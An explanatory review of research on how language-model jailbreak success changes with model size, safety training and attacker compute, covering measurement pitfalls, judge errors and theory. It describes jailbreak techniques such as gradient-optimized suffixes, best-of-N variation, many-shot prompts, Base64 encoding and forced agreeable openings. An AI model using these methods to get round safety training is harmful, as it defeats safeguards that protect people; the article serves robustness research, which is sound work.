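# How Language Model Jailbreak Robustness Changes with Model Size, Safety Training and Attack Compute

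## What does a jailbreak scaling trend measure?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. In pretraining, developers train it on a large body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

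*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first is that models are trained both to follow instructions and to stay safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. The second is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. The distribution-shift account builds on this second weakness and holds that jailbreaks work because the input is unlike what safety training covered. The worst-case account emphasizes the attacker, who searches for the input on which the model is weakest. Such an input can exist even if the model behaves well on average.

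Scaling trends can help us choose between these accounts. A scaling trend shows how often jailbreaks succeed as model size, the developers' safety effort or the attacker's effort increases. Researchers have to decide how to measure both the success rate and the quantity that increases, and these decisions can change the conclusion even though a graph of the trend doesn't show them.

### Counting successes

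The vertical axis usually shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests (or test items) on which an attack gets the response the model should have refused or avoided. The name is a little misleading because the rate counts goals achieved rather than successful attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who tries 50 versions of one request and gets a single harmful answer scores the same on that request as an attacker who needed one try.

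The chance that a jailbreak succeeds depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p (the per-prompt success rate), and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p is 1%, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, even though no single attempt has become more effective.

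Published comparisons have mixed these counts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, in which a method that resamples answers under many settings scored 89% and a gradient-based attack scored 31%. The resampling method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the gradient-based attack had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time, so the two percentages can't show which method is better.

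The measured trend also depends on the choice of test items. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only items that the model handled correctly before the attack, because a mistake on any other item might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. A lack of ability can also make a weak model look safe, because it fails to answer. Most of the paper's experiments use classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. An earlier account of the work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), explains that classification was chosen because a label is right or wrong, and a spam email is still spam after an attacker adds a few odd tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end. These tests are somewhat less realistic, though, because fooling a spam filter is not the same as getting a chatbot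 to write something dangerous.

### The judge and its errors

When the answer is free text, a judge, either a person or a program, has to decide whether it counts as a success. Human experts are slow and expensive, so nearly all large studies use an automated judge. Early studies used string matching, which counted any response that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). Later judges are mostly language models that grade the response against written instructions.

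The choice of judge can change measured success rates enough to reverse an attack's ranking. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small open models. Keyword matching gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks in the study. A language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Many of the answers counted as successes did not comply with the request. On one model, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

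Evidence on the accuracy of the better judges conflicts. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 responses. The best judge, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four judges against 6,642 human-labeled responses and found that they performed close to chance.

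Sampling probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues showed people only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the people agreed on just 1,437 of them. This filtering removed easy refusals before the test, so "close to chance" describes how judges perform on the harder responses that remained, not on everything a model writes.

But an attack with many tries gets its successes from the remaining hard cases. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 90 tries per request will appear to succeed on about 60% of requests, even if the model refuses every time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the most tries had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar inflation when they sent 50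 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The success rate was 100% of requests by keyword matching, 50% by a language-model judge, and roughly 42% by an informal human reading.

For a scaling trend, the worst case is a judge whose errors differ from model to model. With one attempt per request, the measured success rate is, on average,

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

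Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed on half of all requests to each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. Judge errors can therefore create a false trend when they differ between models. If they were the same for every model, they would shift the curve without changing its direction. Unequal errors are a concern for graphs that compare models by size, because Schwinn and colleagues found the outputs of smaller models slightly harder to judge.

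### What the attacker may do

A success rate also assumes a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, see and spend. An attacker might be allowed to add a few tokens at the end of a request, or to rewrite it entirely. Some attackers have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while others can only send text and read replies.

Gradient-based search appends a short string to the request and uses the model's derivatives to find token changes that make the unwanted response more likely, so it requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without the target's weights can run the search on an open model and try the resulting string on the target, where it may or may not work. Howe and colleagues also use two searches that don't use derivatives. One keeps a small pool of promising strings and extends them token by token. The other draws random tokens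 until a string works.

The other main families need only ordinary text access. In rewriting attacks, a second language model revises the request after reading the target's replies. Best-of-N attacks try N randomly varied versions of a request, with changes such as scrambled letters or capitals, and succeed if any version works. Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of the bad behavior before making the request. Template attacks wrap the request in a ready-made disguise from a fixed list.

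Moving the attack to a different place in the input can change how models rank by robustness. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, with attack text planted in two places, which it calls the data surface and the schema surface. Of 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped order between the two surfaces, so the ranking under one threat model poorly predicted the ranking under the other.

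### What the horizontal axis counts

Three of the common horizontal axes measure what developers put into a model before anyone else attacks it. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Pretraining compute is the amount of computation used in the first stage of training. Defense compute is the amount used to make the model robust, mainly through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, collects the inputs that fool it, and trains it on them with the right responses.

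Reasoning length measures the compute used at inference, as the number of tokens a model generates before it answers a request. The attacker's effort is measured either as attempts per request or as attack compute in FLOPs.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) introduced the rule of thumb that the field still uses to estimate compute. Running a model forward over one token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives this figure from one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing gradients takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The rule omits a term that grows with the length of the text, so it undercounts the FLOPs for very long prompts, including many-shot ones.

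Take an attacker who makes 10,000 tries of 500 tokens each on a 7-billion-parameter model:

2 × (7 × 10^9) × (10,000 × 500) = 7 × 10^16 FLOPs.

Pretraining a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens, the amount behind the Qwen2.5 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, costs

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^23 FLOPs.

The attack uses roughly a ten-millionth of pretraining compute. The parameter count cancels in that ratio, so the same 10,000 tries on a model ten times the size would take ten times the FLOPs but the same share of pretraining compute. This is why Howe and colleagues express attack compute as a share of pretraining when they compare models of different sizes. A larger model can look harder to attack when effort is measured in FLOPs, even if the attack takes the same number of tries.

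The 7 × 10^16 figure covers only the target model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts every model used in an attack, including judges and helpers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter judge that processed about 2,000 tokens per verdict. Including such a judge in the example would add 3.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, bringing the attack's total compute to more than five times the original figure.

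Attempts also differ in how much compute they use. In the gradient-based attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, each step tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient. On a 7-billion-parameter model with a 100-token input, a step takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOPs, or as much as about 26 of the plain tries above. A jailbreak copied from a public list counts as zero FLOPs, however much work went into finding it, because FLOPs measure machine search and leave out almost all human ingenuity.

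### Reading slopes and logits

These quantities span many orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by a fixed factor. A power law, y = aN^(−b), becomes a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic, because log y = log a − b log N. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in N divides y by 10. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising as a power law. Studies of repeated attempts, such as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), therefore often use its negative logarithm, which approaches zero as the success rate approaches 100%.

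Slopes have a second use when both axes measure compute. Howe and colleagues plot the attack compute needed to reach a 2% success rate against defense compute. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute to maintain that success rate. At a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as much.

Success rates flatten out and crowd together near 0% and 100%. The logit scale spreads them out by plotting log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. With base-10 logarithms, 50% sits at 0, 90% at about 0.95, 99% at about 2, and 1% at about −2. A fall from 2% to 1% is nearly invisible on an ordinary axis, but on a logit axis it takes up as much room as a fall from 50% to 33%. This seems right, since going from 2% to 1% halves the attacker's successes.

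### Why one budget can rank models wrongly

Suppose each attempt to jailbreak model A has a 1% chance of success on any harmful request, while model B always complies with one request in five and never with the rest. With one try per request, attacks succeed on 1% of requests to A and 20% of requests to B, so A looks far safer. By 23 tries, A's success rate exceeds B's. By 100 tries, A's is 63% and B's is still 20%.

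When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2 models choose their words more randomly, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of two versions of Qwen3-4B, one ordinary and one with extra safety training, reversed as a rewriting attack used more compute. The ordinary version was more robust at low compute, so anyone who stopped testing early enough would have chosen the wrong model. Beyond a certain point, the safety-trained version was more robust. After ten queries, the attack's success rate was 98% against the ordinary version and 75% against the safety-trained one.

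The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a model trained to write adversarial strings did better on the first try than random changes to spelling and capitalization. The random changes had overtaken it by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries their success rate was about 93%, compared with about 75% for the trained model.

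Even where the order of models holds, results at a single budget can hide how many attempts an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that a model that complies on the first attempt and one that refuses nine times before complying on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate at a budget of ten, though the second takes ten times as many attempts to jailbreak.

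## What does each explanation of jailbreaks predict as models and attacks grow?

Researchers studying chatbots proposed the distribution-shift account of jailbreaks in 2023, after jailbreaks of ChatGPT had spread on social media. The worst-case account is older and comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers had by then spent about a decade finding tiny changes to a picture that make a model mislabel it.

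### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* calls the gap in coverage mismatched generalization. One example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. A large model learns Base64 from its pretraining data, and its ability to follow instructions carries over to requests written in it. Safety training probably contains no such requests, so refusal training doesn't carry over, and the model may answer a harmful request as if it were harmless. This can't be checked directly because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the study attacked, keep their training data secret. The success of attacks built on this principle is indirect evidence for the explanation.

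The conflict between following instructions and staying safe is called competing objectives, and attackers can exploit it with ordinary inputs. One attack asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Training has taught the model not to refuse such a harmless instruction, and text that opens in agreement rarely turns into a refusal, so the model goes on to answer. When a plain greeting replaced the agreeing phrase, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

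*Jailbroken* argues that scale alone will fix neither weakness. Competing objectives come from the quantity that developers choose to optimize. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, that quantity combined a reward based on human preferences, a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, and a term for predicting ordinary text. A larger model trained to optimize the same combination faces the same trade-off between safety and its other goals.

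Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand most harmful requests written in Base64, so it didn't answer them, while the more capable GPT-4 could read them and answered some. Attackers can also combine ways of disguising a request, and safety training has to hold on every combination. Twenty disguises make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The proposed remedy is "safety-capability parity", which means making the safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't flag a harmful request written in it.

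This argument shows that scale doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that scale won't help. The effect of scale depends largely on what a model learns from safety training. If it learns to refuse only requests that look like the training examples, each new ability opens a new safety gap. But a larger model might close many of these gaps by itself if it learns to recognize harm in anything it can read.

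Recent work gives some support to the first possibility. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) examines harmful text that breaks off midway for the model to finish. Safety training on three kinds of unfinished prompt made the model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds, which suggests that the model had learned surface patterns. The training also conflicted with the model's pretrained tendency to continue text coherently, so both weaknesses from 2023 may have been present in the same experiment. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case about compound attacks. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training does not extend to the combination.

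*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, describes a capability threshold for disguised requests. Below the threshold, a model gives a harmless reply only because it doesn't understand the request. Above it, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers that disguise. If this is right, the success rate of any one disguise should rise as models become able to understand it and fall once developers train against it. A graph that covers only part of this period could show the rate either rising or falling.

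### The search for the weakest input

The worst-case account starts from the attacker's side. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and developer as a single optimization problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and θ is the model's weights. The loss L is large when the model gets the answer wrong. The attacker chooses a change δ from a set S of allowed changes and adds it to the input to make the loss as large as possible. The developer looks for weights that keep this worst loss small on average (E) over all inputs. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximum and minimizes the average loss on unaltered inputs, so a model can behave well on average and still behave terribly on inputs that an attacker picks.

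Adversarial training is the practical version of this min-max problem. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer's attack approximates it by taking several small steps in the direction that increases the loss. The approximation needs to be good, because when the allowed changes to the input were large enough, networks trained against a one-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to the multi-step one.

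The formula also defines "robust" exactly. If the loss is close to zero for every change in S, no allowed attack will work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S. In the image experiments, S consisted of shifts to each pixel by a small fixed amount, and the model was only partly protected even against those. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model correctly labeled 87% of unaltered test images and 46% under the strongest attack.

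Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness requires a larger network. To classify an image and everything near it correctly, a model needs a more complicated boundary between classes than it needs for the image alone. Small networks trained against a strong attack ended up assigning every image to the same class. Under the worst-case account, this is a separate reason to expect larger models to be more robust, but mainly when the developer also spends compute on adversarial training.

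*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applied this thinking to chatbots. Safety training had made models harmless in ordinary use, and the paper tested whether they stayed harmless on the worst inputs. The first results looked reassuring. Two text attacks from earlier research, allowed 30 tokens, made the safety-trained open chatbot Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time.

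That could mean Vicuna was robust or the attacks were poor. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built a test on which a perfect attack would always succeed. They tried huge numbers of inputs on GPT-2, a small older model, until they found some that produced a particular rare word, then tested whether the attacks could find an input that did the same. The better attack solved 11% of cases, or 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Since it missed most of the failures known to exist, its results on Vicuna can't show that Vicuna was robust.

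Results were clearer for attacks through images, which succeeded every time on the open models that accept both images and text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed against text-only models. Gradient-based attacks that append a string to the request soon confirmed this.

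The worst-case account is hard to refute because its supporters can always answer a failed attack by saying that a better one would have worked. They have been right often enough to make this answer credible. If the success rate levels off as attack compute grows, the model may have no more weak points within reach, or the search may have stalled. Tests with known solutions can distinguish between these possibilities, but they depend on brute force and so require a lot of compute on large models.

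*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) restates the account as a standard for evaluation, which is that a defense should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how the defense works and has no artificial limit on compute. It objects to the common practice of testing defenses on a fixed list of old jailbreaks. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure worst-case robustness. A fixed list mostly measures whether safety training covered its prompts, which is what matters in the distribution-shift account.

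### How errors in noise imply errors nearby

The two accounts share a central idea, and the clearest demonstration of it comes from research on images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of failure that researchers had mostly studied separately: the mistakes a model makes on randomly corrupted images, a simple form of distribution shift, and the mistakes an attacker finds by searching close to a clean image.

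Suppose we make noisy copies of an image that the model labels correctly, adding to every pixel random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model mislabels a share m of the copies. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane at distance d from the original image.

Only one part of the noise can push a copy over the boundary, namely the part that points straight at it. That part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A copy crosses when this part exceeds d, so

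m = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ × Φ^(−1)(m).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ^(−1) is its inverse. If the model mislabels 1% of noisy copies, Φ^(−1)(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error lies 2.33σ away.

The noisy copies are much farther from the original, because noise spreads over all n pixel values and puts a typical copy at a distance of σ√n. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a typical copy is about 55σ away. A 1% error rate among these copies implies an error only 2.33σ from the original, more than 20 times closer. Random noise rarely reaches that error because almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't lead toward it.

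Now suppose that better training cuts the error rate from 1% to one in a million. The nearest error moves from 2.33σ to 4.75σ, so a ten-thousandfold improvement in average behavior roughly doubles the distance an attacker must cover. A further thousandfold improvement, to one in a billion, would increase that distance only to about 6σ.

How much the improvement helps depends on how the attacker searches. An attacker who draws noisy copies at random needs 100 tries on average when the error rate is 1% and a million when it is one in a million, which is ten thousand times as many. For an attacker who can see which way the boundary lies, the boundary is only about twice as far away, so the same training barely slows the attack.

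Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers, because real networks don't have flat boundaries. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained model deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than the formula implies.

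They also used a theorem showing that, for any boundary, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ^(−1)(m) of an error. Attackers usually start from the clean original instead, and the theorem doesn't cover its distance to an error. The formula gives that distance exactly only if the boundary is flat. Otherwise it is an approximation that needs testing.

Resistance to small adversarial changes and accuracy on noisy inputs usually improve together, but one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits became resistant to small changes without getting any better in noise. Training can therefore protect a model against small changes to its input without improving its average behavior on corrupted inputs.

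Protection also varied with the type of corruption. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved the model's accuracy on noisy images, but on images with the most severe contrast distortion its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. The distribution-shift account emphasizes this kind of failure, where training that helps with one kind of change can hurt with another.

### What carries over to text

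Text is discrete, so a prompt has no σ and a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The general lesson that rare failures are easier to reach than their rarity suggests still has counterparts for text, but each needs assumptions that real language doesn't meet exactly.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) measures distance as the number of symbols an attacker replaces. Suppose each input has n independently drawn symbols and the model fails on a share m of inputs. The paper's result implies that at least half of all inputs lie within √(n × ln(2/m)) replacements of a failure. For inputs of 10,000 symbols, this limit is about 230 replacements when m is 1% and about 381 when m is one in a million. So a ten-thousandfold cut in failures again less than doubles the limit.

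The bound is weaker for short prompts. With 100 symbols and a failure rate of 1%, it allows 23 replacements, nearly a quarter of the text. The assumption of independence is also badly wrong for language, because each word depends on the ones around it. The earlier result showed only that such failures exist. Under the same assumption, a follow-up paper, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), showed that an attacker can find them in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

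Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. In a well-aligned model, α is tiny before any prompt is given. Each sentence in a prompt changes these two weights, because the model adjusts its predictions to fit the text so far. A sentence typical of the bad part raises that part's weight relative to the good part's by a factor of about e^β on average, where β measures how different the two parts are.

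The attacker can keep adding such sentences until the bad part dominates. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behavior within ε of the bad part's level. The rarity of the bad behavior enters only through its logarithm. Cutting α from 1% to one in a million adds about 9.2/β sentences. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, the estimates of β run from 5 to 20, so the extra protection amounts to somewhere between half a sentence and two sentences.

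The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, and it assumes that a model really is such a mixture. No one knows how to extract the two parts from a working model, so the experiments used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. The estimated β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pretrained one. This could mean that safety training had made bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

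Other parts of the explanation developed for images don't apply to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the limit on the attacker no longer serves its purpose. With images, a bound on pixel changes ensures that the picture still shows the same thing, because turning a cat into a dog and getting the label "dog" isn't an attack. With jailbreaks, a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. This leaves no natural set S of allowed changes, and without S there is no guarantee of the kind Mądry and colleagues defined.

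Searching for attacks is also harder, because text can't be changed in small steps. A gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which token to change, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting optimization as close to random search. Automated attacks reliably outperform human attackers on images, but Rando and colleagues report that the strongest attacks on language models often came from human experts, who used role-play, long conversations and persuasion.

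As a result, distance is a poor guide to how much compute an attacker needs to find a failure in text. In an image, a nearby error usually takes little compute to find because the gradient points toward it. In text, a long search can miss a failure only a few tokens away, as the tests on GPT-2 showed. Real text attacks probably lie somewhere between the two attackers in the noise example, one who needs compute in proportion to the rarity of failures and one who needs only slightly more as failures become rarer. Where they lie has to be measured, and it determines how much protection a given amount of safety training provides.

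### Where the predictions differ

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, fit both accounts into the min-max formula, which takes an average over inputs and, inside it, a maximum over the attacker's changes. Developers can get the average wrong if their training prompts poorly represent the prompts people write (the distribution-shift problem), or the maximum wrong if the attack they train against fails to find the worst change to each prompt (the worst-case problem). Hu and colleagues argue that work on adversarial training for language models has focused on the maximum and neglected the average. That would explain how a model can resist an elaborate optimized string but answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense.

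Testing whether prompts transfer between models could help tell the two kinds of failure apart. Some prompts would probably draw a harmful response from almost any model, because models learn from much the same text. Hu and colleagues call these data-specific and expect them to transfer. Model-specific prompts exploit the quirks of a single network and mostly shouldn't transfer. If attackers who spend more compute find mainly prompts that work on one model, their extra success comes from searching for that model's weak points, whereas prompts that work across models reveal gaps in coverage that developers share.

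Both accounts can be partly right, so the useful trends are those on which their predictions differ. Model size on its own is a poor test because neither account predicts that a larger model will become robust without more safety training, although only the distribution-shift account explains why larger models might comply with disguised requests that smaller ones can't interpret. Repeated random attempts are also a poor test. Both accounts predict that success rises with the number of tries, either because some variants fall outside the coverage of safety training or because the attacker is sampling for weak points.

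Comparing attacks at equal compute is more informative. Under the distribution-shift account, an optimized search should have little advantage over an unusual but natural rewording, because both work by producing prompts unlike those in training. Under the worst-case account, the search should succeed more often because it uses feedback from the model under attack. If it does, that is good evidence for the worst-case account, but if it doesn't, the search may just have been weak.

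Reasoning could help under either account. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, note that adversarial training requires developers to know possible attacks in advance, whereas a model that reasons may be able to apply its safety rules to inputs unlike those in training. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, hypothesize that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data. Under the worst-case account, an attacker can also search for prompts that defeat the reasoning model, so gains against fixed prompts may shrink against an attacker who adapts.

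When both sides double their spending, neither account predicts a definite rate. The distribution-shift account predicts an advantage for the developer if the developer's extra spending covers whole new kinds of input. The worst-case account predicts a larger advantage for the attacker the more efficient the search is, because the attacker needs to find only one input that the developer failed to protect. Few of these papers list their predictions, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

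| What changes | Distribution-shift account | Worst-case account | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | No reliable gain; new abilities can open new gaps | No reliable gain; weak inputs remain | Agree, so the overall trend can't decide |
| Breadth of safety training | Large, lasting gains on the kinds of input it covers | Gains against short searches; longer ones still succeed | Differ when the attacker has a large budget |
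| Repeated random attempts | Success rises as some variants fall outside coverage | Success rises as long as each try has some chance | Agree, so the trend can't decide |
| Optimized search at equal cost | Little advantage over unusual natural prompts | Clear advantage | Differ, but a loss for the search proves little |
| Transfer to unseen attacks | Protection fades as attacks look less like the training examples | Protection holds for all allowed changes if training used a strong attack, and carries no guarantee beyond them | Differ inside the training threat model; agree that protection can fail outside it |
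| Reasoning length | Helps where the model can relate the input to what it learned in training | Helps against fixed attacks, less against attackers who adapt | Agree on fixed attacks; differ on adaptive ones |
| Both sides double their spending | Defender gains if the money buys new coverage | Attacker gains if search is efficient | Differ in direction, but neither gives a rate |

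## Are larger models harder to jailbreak?

Larger models usually resist jailbreaks better than smaller ones if both have had safety training, though there are many exceptions. Without safety training, larger models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Most of the evidence comes from released models, whose developers changed the training data and safety training along with the size, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size.

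Early results were mixed. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found a weak tendency for larger models to be more resistant to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior), but they tested only three sizes, as Howe and colleagues point out. Pal (2026) reports in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* that HarmBench (2024), a widely used benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, showed no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

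### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues ran the cleanest test of size alone. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens and so differ in little besides size. They turned each model into a classifier, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained every classifier on 20,000 examples of its task, none of them adversarial.

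The classifiers performed six tasks. Two were everyday text classification tasks, spotting spam and deciding whether a movie review is positive. Two involved judging which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or more harmless. The other two were mechanical, checking whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. Howe and colleagues attacked the classifiers with the gradient-based search and the two simpler searches described earlier, each adding 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the text.

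On movie reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one. Model size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on movie reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and there was no clear pattern on helpfulness. The other searches gave similarly mixed results.

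Nobody has a good explanation for why larger models are more robust on some tasks and not on others. Improvement in accuracy does not fully explain it. On movie reviews, where size did help, accuracy before any attack rose from 86% for the smallest Pythia model to about 96% for the largest. On spam, even the smallest model was 98% accurate, which could explain why size did not help there. But on word length, accuracy rose from 88% to 96% and robustness did not improve.

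Only the direction of each curve is informative. Differences in height between tasks mean little because Howe and colleagues ran the gradient-based attack for ten steps on some tasks and two on others, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

Model size had a more consistent effect on how much compute the attacker needed. Attacks on larger Pythia models took more search steps to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models took about the same number regardless of size. Attacking a larger model always took more FLOPs. When Howe and colleagues divided the attack's compute by the compute used for pretraining, the ratio was still usually higher for larger models, but on spam, the success rate of one of the simpler searches rose faster against the larger Pythia models.

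### Why refusal looked different

Howe and colleagues' one refusal task used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions. They attacked the versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and found that robustness rose with every step up in model size.

They attribute this to safety training. In their separate experiments with adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, so the same safety training may have a greater effect on a larger model. If so, size helps indirectly, and only when the developer provides safety training.

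This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training because the task changed too, and refusing a harmful question is a different kind of task from spotting spam. Alibaba has also disclosed less about how it trained Qwen2.5 than Pythia's developers did about Pythia, and the larger Qwen2.5 models may have had more or better safety training.

The measured trend also leaves out part of the gap between small and large models, because Howe and colleagues count only questions that a model refused before any attack. The smallest model refused about 56% of the questions and the largest refused 98%, so the smallest model's score omits the harmful questions that it would answer without a jailbreak.

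### Correlations across released models

Another approach is to collect many released models and check whether the more capable ones are more robust. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) did this with 26 chat models. They combined results on twelve ability tests into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each of six robustness tests. This correlation is 100% when both measures rank the models in the same order and −100% when the orders are opposite. They also calculated correlations with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

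Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher number always means a safer model. For jailbreaks, the score is the share of attacks that failed.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and rephrasing | 65.5% | 69.2% |
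| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with word changes optimized against open chatbots | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Requests that a second language model has rewritten | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Gradient-based attack | Requests with an optimized string at the end | −28.4% | −9.2% |

The first three tests measure whether a model answers harmless questions correctly, and more capable models do better on them. But their scores mostly reflect ordinary language skill. Scores on the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE have a 61.7% correlation with capability, about the same as scores on the attacked versions, so the attacks add little to what the questions already measured.

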